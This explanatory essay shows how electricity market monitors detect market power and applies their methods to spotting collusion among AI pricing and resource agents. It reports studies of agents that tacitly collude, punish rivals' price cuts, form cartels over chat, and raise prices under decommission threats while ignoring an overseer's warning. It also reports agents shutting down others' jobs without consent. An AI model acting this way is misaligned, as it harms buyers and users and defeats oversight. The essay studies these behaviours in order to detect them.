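# What electricity market surveillance teaches about detecting coordination among learning agents

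## How a power auction works and what its monitors look for

Electricity market surveillance is the routine inspection of wholesale power auctions for sellers who push the price above the competitive level. Before the 1990s, a single regulated utility usually owned the power stations and the wires in its area. Governments then began to break up these utilities and make power stations compete to supply the grid. A few large sellers now sell through the same auction every hour, or every five minutes in some places, and official monitors study their offers.

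A learning agent is software that chooses its own actions and improves them from experience or by reasoning, such as a bidding program trained by trial and error or an agent built on a language model. When several of these agents trade, divide up resources or share out work, they may start acting together without anyone telling them to. Power market monitors have spent three decades looking for the same kind of conduct in companies, with better data than most regulators get. They measure harm well and can often show that one seller had the power to raise the price by itself, but they have rarely proved that sellers coordinated.

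### From offers to a clearing price

Each seller tells the system operator, the organisation that keeps the grid in balance, how much power it will supply from each generating unit and at what price. The operator accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until they cover demand. The price of the last accepted offer is the clearing price. In a uniform-price auction, every accepted seller receives that price, including sellers who asked for far less.

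Australia runs a fast version of this auction. Each generator fixes ten prices the night before and can then move quantities among them almost until the power flows, according to *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a paper by staff of the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules. Sellers settle at a new price every five minutes, compared with every 30 minutes before 2021 and typically every hour elsewhere. Some operators also compute a separate price for each point on the network, so a congested line can turn one district into a small, separate market.

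A small seller in such an auction has good reason to offer at cost, because it is paid the clearing price even when that is higher than its offer. If it offers above cost and the price clears between its cost and its offer, it loses a profitable sale. AEMC staff note that this reasoning holds only for a seller that can't predict its rivals' offers or fix them by collusion.

"Cost" here means marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. For a gas plant, the main part is fuel. Wolak (2014), in *Regulating Competition in Wholesale Electricity Supply*, calculates it by multiplying the price of fuel by the plant's heat rate, the heat energy it uses to make a kilowatt-hour. With gas at $7 per million British thermal units (BTU), a plant that uses 9,000 BTU per kilowatt-hour spends $63 on fuel for each megawatt-hour (MWh), and one that uses 14,000 spends $98. Marginal cost also includes other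 running costs.

Marginal cost also includes any profit the seller gives up by not selling the power later or elsewhere, and this profit is hard to pin down. A high price in a neighbouring market is a fair reason to ask for more at home. But Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) point out in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* that the neighbour's price may itself come from market power, and that even perfectly competitive sellers will then bring the higher price into the home market.

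### Three firms and 750 megawatts

In a simple example, three large firms, A, B and C, each own 400 megawatts (MW) of capacity that costs $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run. A group of small producers owns another 500 MW that costs $60 per MWh. Demand is 750 MW whatever the price.

If everyone offers all their capacity at cost, the operator has 1,200 MW at $30 to choose from, and the price is $30. If A shuts down completely, B and C still offer 800 MW at $30, so the price stays the same and A only loses its own sales. The same is true if B or C shuts down alone.

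If A and B now each offer 250 MW at $30, C offers 249 MW at $30, and all three price the rest of their capacity above $60, the $30 offers total 749 MW. The operator has to buy its last megawatt from a small producer at $60, which sets the price for all the power sold. Buyers pay 750 × $30 = $22,500 more for that hour. Of this, A and B each gain $7,500 in profit and C gains $7,470. The remaining $30 is wasted because a $60 plant produced one megawatt-hour that a $30 plant could have produced.

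The split is typical of the industry. Borenstein and colleagues stress that when customers hardly respond to price, market power has little effect on how much electricity they use. It moves money from buyers to sellers and replaces some cheap production with more expensive production.

### Why it takes so little

Sellers benefit from the physical constraints on electricity. Supply has to equal demand at every moment, storage is expensive, and a plant running at full capacity can't produce more however high the price goes. Borenstein and colleagues found that almost nobody in the United States paid a retail price that changed from hour to hour, so households had no reason to use less electricity when the wholesale price spiked. Under these conditions, they argue, a firm with a very small share of the market can still have a lot of power over the price.

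The three-firm example shows how quickly this can happen. If demand rises from 750 to 850 MW on a hot afternoon, B and C together can supply only 800 MW of it at $30. A can then raise the price to $60, without help from anyone, by offering just 49 MW and pricing the rest too high to be bought. A makes $1,470 an hour where it would have made nothing. B and C, which have held back nothing, gain far more, making $12,000 each. A owns 24% of the capacity both before and after demand rises, which is why the usual measures of concentration work badly for electricity and why monitors have developed tests of whether demand can be met without a given seller.

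A high price alone doesn't prove that firms held back capacity, though. If demand reaches 1,300 MW, the operator needs 100 MW from the small producers even when all three firms offer every megawatt at cost, and the price is $60, the same as when the firms held back. ACER's *Guidance on the Application of REMIT*, which the European Union's energy regulators' agency wrote for national authorities enforcing the EU's law against energy market abuse, distinguishes an "abnormal" price from an "artificial" one. A shortage of generation can justify an extreme price. An artificial price differs from what fair competition would have produced, though it may look ordinary. To tell them apart, a monitor has to work out the competitive price, which requires knowing costs and available capacity.

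### Withholding

Withholding means keeping profitable capacity out of the market, and monitors distinguish two kinds. NYISO's *Conduct Warranting Mitigation* (2023), part of the New York grid operator's binding rules, defines physical withholding as not offering output from a plant that could have run. The obvious case is falsely reporting a breakdown. The definition also covers running a plant below the grid operator's instructions without a physical reason, and changing its technical settings without justification. Economic withholding means offering the plant's output at an unjustifiably high price, so that the plant doesn't run or sets the clearing price.

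In the example, A, B and C withheld 451 MW economically. They could have reported that capacity as broken instead, and buyers would have paid the same $60.

Some innocent conduct looks like withholding. Plants do break, and under NYISO's rules a company that sells its power in another market for a better price has not withheld it. The general test in those rules is whether the conduct would have been in the company's interest if it had no market power. A company that can't influence the price gains nothing by leaving a $30 plant idle when the price is $60, so if the plant was fit to run and had no better use, market power is the likely explanation.

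The rules apply to conduct "by a single firm or by multiple firms acting in concert", so the operator can correct an offer without first finding out whether the seller coordinated with others. Brown, Eckert and Silveira (2023), in *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, a survey that draws on the experience of several countries, observe that monitoring agencies generally look for market power, whether firms exercise it separately or together. As a result, thirty years of successful monitoring have produced less evidence about coordination than one might expect.

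### Alone or together

To see how much a single firm can influence the price, economists look at its residual demand, the demand left after subtracting what all other sellers offer. When A and B offer all their capacity, nothing is left for C at any price above $30, so C cannot raise the price above that level. When A and B offer only 250 MW each, C faces a residual demand of 250 MW at every price between $30 and $60, and it can raise the price to $60 on its own by offering 249 MW.

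C also has little to gain by offering more. If it offered all 400 MW at $30, the price would fall to $30 and C would earn nothing. The most it could gain is about $27 an hour, by pricing its spare capacity one cent below $60 and selling one extra megawatt. So each firm's restraint is very nearly its best response, the action that earns it the most given what the others are doing. But if all the firms were competing fully, none could gain by holding back alone.

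This differs from the textbook cartel, where every member wants to undercut the others. Brown and colleagues report similar patterns from the theory of uniform-price auctions, where colluding firms often offer most of their capacity at low prices and only a small part at the high price, because undercutting that part would lower the price for everyone. The AEMC staff worry about a mild form of this in Australia. In their illustration, each generator holds back a tenth of the quantity in its lower price bands, and the clearing price rises while each risks only a little of its output.

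Unilateral market power is the ability of one seller, acting alone, to raise the price profitably. A has it at 850 MW but not at 750. Coordination is when several agents act as if they shared an interest that none of them would serve if acting alone, whether or not they agreed to it. Explicit collusion is coordination reached by communication or agreement, for example if the three firms settled on 250, 250 and 249 MW over the telephone. Tacit collusion requires no communication or agreement. Each firm holds back because it expects the others to respond if it competes harder, which it may have learned from months of daily auctions.

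Explicit and tacit collusion could produce identical offers to the operator. Competition law generally forbids explicit collusion, but authorities may be unable to prosecute tacit collusion at all. It is debatable whether the example requires either kind, because its high-price and low-price outcomes are both nearly stable within a single hour, without any threat of later retaliation. Brown and colleagues cite the economist Friedel Bolle for the view that firms also collude tacitly when they coordinate on the most profitable of several such outcomes.

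Power markets have features that make collusion easier. Borenstein and colleagues list daily contact between the same firms, which gives them time to develop "subtle communication", and similar plants with similar costs, which make it easier to settle on a common price. Capacity limits can help or hinder collusion. A firm already running near its maximum can't gain many sales by cheating, but rivals near their own maximum can't punish a cheater by flooding the market. The three economists measured how far California's prices stood above competitive levels, but did not test for collusion.

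A price above marginal cost is not evidence that firms are coordinating. In standard models of a market with few sellers, each firm chooses its output purely in its own interest, and the price still ends up above marginal cost. Brown and colleagues conclude that evidence of market power can't serve as evidence of coordination.

### Who watches, and what they can see

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power markets, and monitoring units attached to the regional grid operators do much of the daily work. FERC's *Enhancement of Electricity Market Surveillance and Analysis through Ongoing Electronic Delivery* (2012) gives these units three jobs: assessing the market's rules and suggesting changes, reporting on how the market performs, and referring suspect behaviour to FERC. Only FERC can act on a referral.

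Monitoring arrangements vary by market. California's monitor is a department of the grid operator, but according to a draft by the Western Energy Board, it is independent of the operator's management and reports to its board. Ontario has a Market Surveillance Panel that can investigate both participants' conduct and the market's efficiency. In the EU, national regulators judge cases.

All these bodies have more detailed data than an ordinary competition authority. When the US Federal Trade Commission screens petrol prices, it can compare one area with another that it believes to be competitive. But a petrol station posts only a single price, while a power seller files a schedule of what it would supply at $30, at $60 and at $300, and files another for the next auction. FERC used to request such data case by case, but since its 2012 order it has required grid operators to send it these offers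 continuously, along with the quantities accepted, each plant's output and estimates of marginal cost. According to Brown and colleagues, American monitors can also see demand, congestion and plant outages.

The cost data exist because regulated utilities once had to justify their expenses to the state, so officials collected the technical characteristics of every generating unit. Borenstein and colleagues combined those records with hourly output to estimate costs in California very accurately. Not every monitor has such good data. Brown and colleagues warn that a plant's characteristics are private information and that owners gain by overstating their costs. Some monitors infer costs from a plant's past offers, which can bias the estimate considerably, and simple estimates often leave out the cost of starting a plant or changing its output.

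Monitors also have trouble seeing forward contracts, in which a generator sells power in advance at a fixed price. These contracts can reverse a firm's incentives. If A had already sold 250 MW this way, it would gain nothing from the jump from $30 to $60, because its buyers had locked in their price. If it had sold 300 MW, the jump would cost it $1,500 an hour, since it would have to cover the missing 50 MW at the new price. A monitor that sees only A's offers can't tell whether A gains or loses from a higher price.

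AEMC staff expect contracts to reduce collusion in Australia for this reason, but they expect the effect to weaken over time because old contracts expire and new ones will cost more if the auction price stays high.

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) has started to close this gap. It says public information gives it "very limited visibility of participants' contracting behaviour", and in December 2025 it made its first order requiring companies to report their electricity contracts. According to AER's *Wholesale Market Monitoring and Reporting* (2025), the first reports were due by 31 March 2026 and cover contracts in force on or after 1 January 2021. Companies then report standard contracts every quarter. For now, the regulator is collecting long-term agreements with wind and solar farms only once, because they were too varied to fit a template.

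Intentions are even harder to identify. ACER advises national regulators to look for them in messages, trading plans and the instructions or code behind a trading algorithm. That works when somebody wrote the plan down, but a program's learned bidding strategy may not appear in any line of its code, and the AEMC staff doubt that its owner could always explain a particular bid. Some Australian sellers already use autobidders, software that builds and submits their bids, and the staff have heard of trading desks left unstaffed overnight.

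### What would correspond among AI agents

Monitoring a population of AI agents in the same way would require someone with access to all the same data: offers, costs, capacities and a price. The closest equivalents to these depend on what the agents do.

| In a power auction | Agents that trade | Agents that allocate resources | Agents that share tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer:** a quantity at a price | Quoted price and quantity | Request for computing time, storage or budget | Statement of which tasks the agent will take |
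| **Cost:** fuel and other running costs, plus profit given up elsewhere | Cost of the goods or service, if the owner discloses it | No clear counterpart | No clear counterpart |
| **Capacity:** what the plant can produce | Stock or credit limit | Quota the agent holds | No clear counterpart |
| **Price:** one clearing price for all | Price of each trade | No clear counterpart unless the system charges for use | No clear counterpart |
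| **Monitor:** an official body that sees every offer | Operator of the trading platform | Operator of the shared system | Whoever runs the agents; no clear counterpart if they have different owners |

The comparison with power auctions works best for agents that trade for money. Without a price, there is no equivalent of the $22,500, and a monitor has to express the harm in another unit, such as delay or unfinished work.

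The gaps in the cost row are worse. When an agent gives up an hour of computing time, its cost is the value of whatever it would have done with that hour, and a monitor has no fuel bill to check that against. Power monitors have the same difficulty with the profit a seller forgoes elsewhere, but that profit is only one part of a cost they can mostly calculate. Without a cost estimate, a monitor has no competitive benchmark and can't distinguish the $60 price caused by a shortage from the $60 price caused by three firms holding back supply.

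Capacity is harder to verify for an agent than for a turbine. An engineer can inspect a turbine that its owner has reported as broken. An agent's report that it can't do a task is hard to check by inspection, because what it can do depends on its tools, its instructions and how long it may work. However, the operator can copy the agent and give it the task again, an advantage that the grid's monitors don't have.

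## Deciding what counts as coordination among learning agents

A monitor that has its data must still decide what to look for. Learning agents that push up a price or leave part of a shared system idle may have agreed to do so, but the same result can arise when each agent acts alone, even if every one of them would earn more by behaving differently.

Several research groups have used a simulated market that helps separate these cases. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In each period, both set their prices at the same time, and a firm that lowers its price draws some, but not all, of its rival's customers. If each firm considers only its own profit in that period, both charge about $1.47. Economists call this the Nash price, because neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92, the monopoly price.

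### Five explanations for a high price

The 47 cents between cost and the Nash price come from unilateral market power, like firm A's power to raise the price to $60 when demand reached 850 MW. A monitor can recognise unilateral market power by checking whether each firm's price is a best response to its rival's. At $1.47, a firm that cuts its price earns less even if its rival never reacts.

Market power of this kind can't explain why both firms would charge $1.80. They may have agreed on that price by message, in which case the messages are the evidence. Or they may have learned, without talking, that if one cuts its price, the other will too. To detect this, a monitor has to see what happens after a cut. If the rival lowers its price further than its own immediate profit would justify, and the firm that cut first ends up worse off, the rival is punishing it.

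Or both agents may run on the same model, which picks $1.80 whatever the other firm does. Each would then choose about the same price against an unfamiliar rival or with no rival, and the match would probably disappear if one firm switched models. Finally, the agents may have failed to learn that cutting the price raises profit. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns $32.66 per period at $1.80. A firm that drops to $1.60 earns $36.34 if the other stays at $1.80. If a monitor forces such a cut and the firm's profit rises without the rival punishing it, the agent was missing an opportunity.

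These explanations can overlap. Two copies of one model may also punish each other, for example.

### Programs that learn to punish

The best-known evidence that software can learn to punish predates language-model agents. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs play this market against each other, with 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation (here, the two prices charged last period) and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit that will follow, now and later. After each period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

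new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, a number below 1, sets how heavily future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but it sometimes picks a random price to gather information, and does so less often over time.

The term with δ lets a program learn from punishment. A firm that cuts its price from $1.80 to $1.60 gains $3.68 in the first period. If its rival then matches the cut, both earn $27.25 in the next period, $5.41 less than before the cut. If δ is high, that loss outweighs the gain, so the value of cutting falls in the program's table until it stops cutting.

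The programs settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the Nash price. When one departed from the high price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the high price. With three or four firms, prices were lower, but substantial collusion remained. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning. Even Australia's five-minute market holds only about 105,000 auctions a year, so such a program could hardly learn from live bidding, although its owner might train it in a simulation first.

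### Collusion or a failure to compete

Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who calls high prices collusion only when they depend on a scheme of rewards and punishments. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes then found Q-learning programs that charged high prices where no such scheme could work, because the programs either had no memory of past prices or were set to maximize only current profit.

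Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, traced the disagreement to how the programs explore. They used a more competitive market, in which every customer buys from the cheaper firm at any price up to $2. The product still costs $1 to make and the programs choose among 15 prices, so competition should drive the price almost to cost.

Asker and his co-authors started their programs with unrealistically high estimates for every price. Such a program tries a price, earns less than its table predicted, and then tries another. It stops experimenting once its estimates match what it earns, so it may never learn that undercutting has become profitable. These programs settled on prices far above cost. Programs without memory that experimented at random lowered their prices to about $1.07, the lowest available price that still made a profit.

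When the programs that experimented at random could remember the last period and gave enough weight to the future, their profits rose to more than 80% of the monopoly level, and they punished forced price cuts. So Q-learning can produce either real collusion or a convincing imitation of it, depending on a design choice that an outside monitor might never see. Epivent and Lambin found that the programs from the 2020 experiment also punish a rival for raising its price. Some textbook collusive strategies do that too, but the 2023 paper concedes that the behavior is puzzling.

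Buyers pay the same whether programs collude or merely fail to learn to compete, but the difference affects what happens when their owners improve them. A program that had failed to learn may start competing, while a better learner may find real collusion sooner. The 2023 paper cites work by Frick in which a more advanced learning method reached collusion much faster than Q-learning, also without supervision.

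### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the $1 market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not exchange messages and were prompted only to maximise long-run profit.

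The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts. One included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Over the last 50 periods, agents with the undercutting prompt charged $1.69 on average, about halfway between the Nash price and the monopoly price. Agents with the profitability prompt charged more, sometimes above $1.92, and earned close to the full monopoly profit.

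Prompt wording also affected profits in an auction. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competition should leave them almost no profit. Agents whose prompt stressed that low bids make winning more profitable kept 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for agents whose prompt stressed that high bids win more often.

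To look for a cause, Fish and colleagues rewound the pricing sessions and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, the next price was about 4 cents higher. Plans to avoid a price war can therefore raise prices, but the effect is small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

In experiments with later models, the prompt's effect on prices has held up better than the near-monopoly prices. In February 2026 the same researchers ran 21 sessions with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. Prices averaged $1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and again found higher prices with the first prompt. But only 5% of those sessions went above the monopoly price, and with the second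 prompt the average fell below the Nash price.

### Forcing a price cut

These price levels don't show whether the agents would punish a rival. Tran and Yu tested this directly in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's next move with what that rival did in the original market.

When one firm cuts its price by 10 cents, even a rival that cares only about current profit will cut by about 3 or 4 cents. Q-learning programs cut by 13 cents, and the original cut lost money, which confirms the 2020 finding. GPT-5.2 cut by about 10 cents, also much more than current profit alone would justify. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the Nash level.

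Most of the other language models priced high for less interesting reasons. In one set of tests, Tran and Yu multiplied all the prices by ten, as if the market had switched currency. An agent that understood the market would have multiplied its own price by ten too. In six of seven cases the agents' prices did not scale this way, which suggests that they were anchoring on particular numbers.

Tran and Yu also weakened one piece of evidence from the earlier study. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if the agents rewarded and punished each other. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent instructed to consider only the current period.

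Their most useful experiment for a monitor produced two pairs of agents with the same prices. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a scripted rival that always copied its last price, and another copy of the model against a rival that kept undercutting it. Each trained agent then competed against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged $2 and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. The researchers then forced one agent in each pair to cut its price by 10%. In the pair trained against the copying rival, the other agent did not respond and the cut was profitable. In the pair trained against the undercutting rival, the other agent matched the cut in full and the cut lost money. Only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced agents that reliably enforced the high price.

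Two agents that never respond to each other's price cuts are hard to classify if they learned to keep prices high because a rival used to match every cut, and still act as if one would. They are colluding if tacit collusion means keeping prices high because a response is expected, but not under Harrington's definition, since neither agent punishes the other for cutting its price.

Reading the agents' reasoning doesn't resolve such cases. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but other models wrote about retaliation and never carried it out. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine language models in markets with two and three firms. The most collusive model was open about its cooperative intent but described inaccurately how it reached its prices. The model that described its decision process most accurately also charged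 more than the Nash price. A monitor therefore can't infer competitive pricing from an accurate account of reasoning, or the reverse.

### Sellers with a chat channel

Agreements are much easier to identify when a monitor can read the agents' messages. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a 2025 online post, tested 13 models in auctions with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Each agent received a prompt with instructions to maximise its profit and an explanation of how to send messages, but no suggested use for them. Sellers used messages to set minimum prices ("Let's hold asks above 60 to maintain price discipline," one wrote) and to take turns at winning the best trades.

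The language model o3, which was also one of the 13 models tested, read the records and scored each game for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores reflect o3's assessment of the conduct and don't measure how far prices rose.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared prices when sellers could talk to each other and when they couldn't. Five buyers and five sellers traded metal for 30 rounds, in ten sessions with communication and ten without. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Sellers who could talk coordinated more and asked for higher prices. Their trades averaged $90.52, against $87.71 for sellers who couldn't. They earned less in total, $451 against $613, but earnings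 varied so much between sessions that the difference may be chance. A monitor reading the messages would have found a cartel, even though its members gained little or nothing from it.

Pressure from management changed prices more than the channel did. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with thin margins, trades averaged $96.26. Without that threat, a warning that an overseer was reading the messages lowered the average to $86.24. With both the threat and the warning, the average was $96.16, so the warning had almost no effect on sellers under pressure.

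### One model, one choice

Agents can also move together because they reason alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and two servers to choose from. Server A could handle six jobs per round and server B two. In one test, all the agents ran on GPT-6 Luna and could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A rejected switched to B, and the eight that B rejected went back to A.

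This crowding served nobody's interest, though from outside it looks like tight coordination. In the first round, an agent had a 6 in 16 chance of a place at A and would have been certain of one at B. An agent that left the crowd would have got its job done, without the punishment a cartel member can expect for breaking an agreement.

In another test, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more and finished more jobs when their numbers differed than when everyone had the same one. The overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed. Monitors can run a similar check by varying an irrelevant input from agent to agent and seeing whether the agents stop moving together.

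Replacing some of the agents with a different model is a less clear test, because it may also disrupt real collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether collusion survives differences between agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. According to the summary in *AI and collusion* (2026), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, they found that a greater number and diversity of agents can reduce the risk. When rival power companies buy the same bidding software, there is a similar question about where their common behaviour comes from.

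### Bad results without a common aim

Some groups of agents do badly because they fail to act together. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five models in 77 scenarios where people with different goals shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking or a queue for software changes. They compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent.

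The teams usually did worse than the coordinator. With a shared computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30% of the best achievable total, while the coordinator completed 64%. Teams that could not send messages completed 7%. In this setting, a monitor that looked only at results would find a large loss and might suspect the agents of working against their users.

The records suggest more ordinary causes. As teams running on GPT-5.6-sol grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. In the group bookings, one user's request was nearly always sent to the agent responsible for the order, but that agent had the request in view only about half to two-thirds of the time when it placed the order. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 sessions with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.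 The request was preserved in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

Conduct could also mislead a monitor here. In the computing budget task, agents running on GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, yet sessions with such interference usually produced more valuable work overall.

These shared tasks also reverse the benchmark used in power markets. A single owner of every power station would be a monopolist, and a market monitor measures harm against what separate, competing sellers would have done. In the shared tasks, the standard is what a single coordinator would achieve, and the separate agents fall short of it. A monitor therefore has to decide whether the agents should compete or cooperate before it can call an outcome harmful.

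### Agreement, joint conduct or harm

A monitor that targets agreement has evidence that people can read, and its target matches what competition law usually requires. It will catch the chat-room cartels, including those that earned their members nothing, but miss the Q-learning programs and every other case in which nobody sent a message.

A monitor that looks for joint conduct can catch silent punishment, but it needs to know what each agent would do after a price cut that may never happen. With AI agents, the monitor can copy the market and force a price cut. Tran and Yu note that if a deployed agent can't be copied, an auditor would have to test it in a replica of its market or compare similar markets, and the results would be less precise. Their test would also clear the pair of agents that charged $2 and never punished anyone, even though buyers paid that pair the same price as the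 pair that punished.

Targeting harm covers both pairs and doesn't require proof of the agents' intent. Power market monitors mostly work this way. The CMA can also use a market investigation to remedy the effects of coordination without first establishing that the firms had a common understanding. But a monitor that targets harm will miss a cartel that has not yet succeeded. Finding harm also doesn't show which remedy is needed, and the remedy differs for agents that punish each other, agents that share a habit and agents that don't read their messages.

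For AI agents, it makes sense to look for harm first and then test the cases where it appears by forcing price cuts and changing the agents' inputs, because these tests take too much work to run on every agent all the time. Looking for harm first only works if the monitor can estimate what the agents would have done had they competed.

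## Measuring how far prices stood above cost in California

In 2000, California's wholesale power market failed so badly that several groups of economists estimated what its prices would have been under competition. They used different data for the same months, and critics examined each of their assumptions, so the case is a good test of how reliable such estimates can be.

### From $31 to $141

California opened its market in April 1998. The new rules required the three utilities that had supplied most of the state to sell nearly all their gas-fired plants, and five companies bought most of them: AES, Reliant, Duke, Southern (later called Mirant) and Dynegy. Each then owned between 16% and 22% of the fossil-fuelled capacity in the market. Competition law wouldn't treat this as especially concentrated, but the grid operator usually called on these plants last, so they set the price in most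 summer hours.

The utilities still had to supply their customers, and they bought the power mainly through the Power Exchange, which held a daily auction for each hour of the following day. They couldn't pass on what they paid, because the state had fixed the retail price of energy at roughly $60 to $65 per MWh. When it did so in 1996, wholesale power looked likely to cost about $30 per MWh.

Puller's *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* reports that wholesale prices averaged $31 from 1998 to May 2000, then $141 over the summer and autumn of 2000. In some hours they reached $750, the price cap at the time. The cap had risen from $250 to $750 in October 1999. The authorities cut it to $500 in July 2000 and to $250 in August, but the average price still rose from $106 in July to $166 in August.

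By mid-December the utilities were paying almost $400 for power they resold at $65 (Ilias and Reynolds, 2007, *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand*). In early January 2001 two of the three utilities were effectively insolvent, and power cuts soon followed. The Power Exchange stopped trading on 31 January. The state took over buying power and had spent about $8 billion by June.

Some of the rise had ordinary causes, including higher gas prices, growing demand and smaller imports from neighbouring states. Power plants around Los Angeles also needed permits to emit nitrogen oxides, and the price of those permits rose from $1 or $2 a pound in early 2000 to about $35 by late August. Economists tried to work out how much of the $141 these causes explained. They used prices, costs and output, and started before the traders' records exposed Enron's schemes.

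### The margin in the three-firm example

The usual measure is the price-cost margin, or Lerner index, which is the price minus marginal cost, divided by the price. When firms A, B and C held back 451 MW, the price rose from $30 to $60. The margin is (60 − 30) ÷ 60, or 50%, so half of the $45,000 that buyers paid for that hour was due to market power.

This calculation has to use the cost of the last plant the operator would have needed if every producer had offered all its capacity. The last plant that actually ran belonged to a small producer and cost $60 to run. A monitor that used that plant's cost would find a margin of zero and miss the problem.

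At a demand of 1,300 MW, where the $60 price comes from a shortage, the margin is zero. At 850 MW, where A can raise the price alone, the margin is 50% again. The measure can therefore distinguish market power from shortage, but it is the same whether one firm held back supply or three did so together.

### Building the competitive benchmark

Borenstein and colleagues estimated the competitive cost in each hour from June 1998 to October 2000 by simulating a market in which every plant sold power whenever the price covered its cost. They had the grid operator's confidential records of hourly output. Two of the three economists sat on the operator's market surveillance committee, which Wolak chaired.

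The estimate starts with the marginal cost of each gas plant, which around Los Angeles included the cost of emissions permits. The plants form a supply curve when ordered from cheapest to most expensive. Higher gas and permit prices raise the whole curve and make it steeper, because the most expensive plants tend to burn the most gas and pollute the most per unit of electricity.

Plants also break down. Counting each plant at its average availability makes the competitive price look too low. Suppose A, B and C each own a single 400 MW plant that is out of order 10% of the time, and demand is 850 MW. On average 1,080 MW is available at $30, so the estimated price would be $30. But 27% of the time at least one plant is out, the others can't cover demand, and the price rises to $60. The true average is about $38. Borenstein and colleagues therefore simulated each hour 100 times, using historical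 failure rates to choose at random which plants were broken, and averaged the results. They did not use the actual outages because owners can time maintenance to raise the price.

The gas plants had to cover only part of demand. The economists subtracted from total demand the output of nuclear plants, wind farms and others that ran regardless of price, along with the output of hydroelectric and geothermal plants. They added a small amount for capacity that the operator adjusts second by second to balance the grid, since its owners couldn't freely sell it as energy.

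Imports were harder to account for, because a high price in California attracts power from other states. At the competitive price, less power would have come in, so California's own plants would have had to produce more at a higher cost. Traders had filed bids with the operator that showed how much they would import at different prices, and the economists used these bids to estimate that imports would typically have been 2.4% lower.

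The competitive price is then the cost of the last gas plant needed to cover what remains. The extra cost to buyers in that hour is:

(actual price − competitive price) × (total output − output paid for under fixed arrangements)

In June 2000 the actual price averaged $120.20 and the competitive price $53.59, and the extra cost was 63% of what buyers paid. Over all 29 months the extra cost was 33% of what they paid, or $5.55 billion. From December to April, when demand was low and water plentiful, the share was below 2% in both years and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the economists had overlooked some large running cost, a gap between the actual and competitive prices should have appeared in those months too.

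*Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2000) estimated that market power raised the cost of electricity by about 16% between June 1998 and September 1999, before the crisis.

### Where the extra $7 billion went

Spending on wholesale power from June to October rose from $2.04 billion in 1999 to $8.98 billion in 2000. Borenstein and colleagues used a competitive price for each hour to divide this spending into production costs, competitive rents and the effect of market power. Competitive rents are the profits that lower-cost plants earn in a competitive market when a more expensive plant sets the price.

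| June to October, $ million | 1999 | 2000 | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost under competition | 950 | 2,428 | 21% |
| Competitive rents | 708 | 2,101 | 20% |
| Market power | 382 | 4,448 | 59% |
| Total | 2,041 | 8,977 | 100% |

Sellers did not keep all of the $4.45 billion, because about $350 million of it went to running expensive plants and importing power while cheaper Californian plants stood idle.

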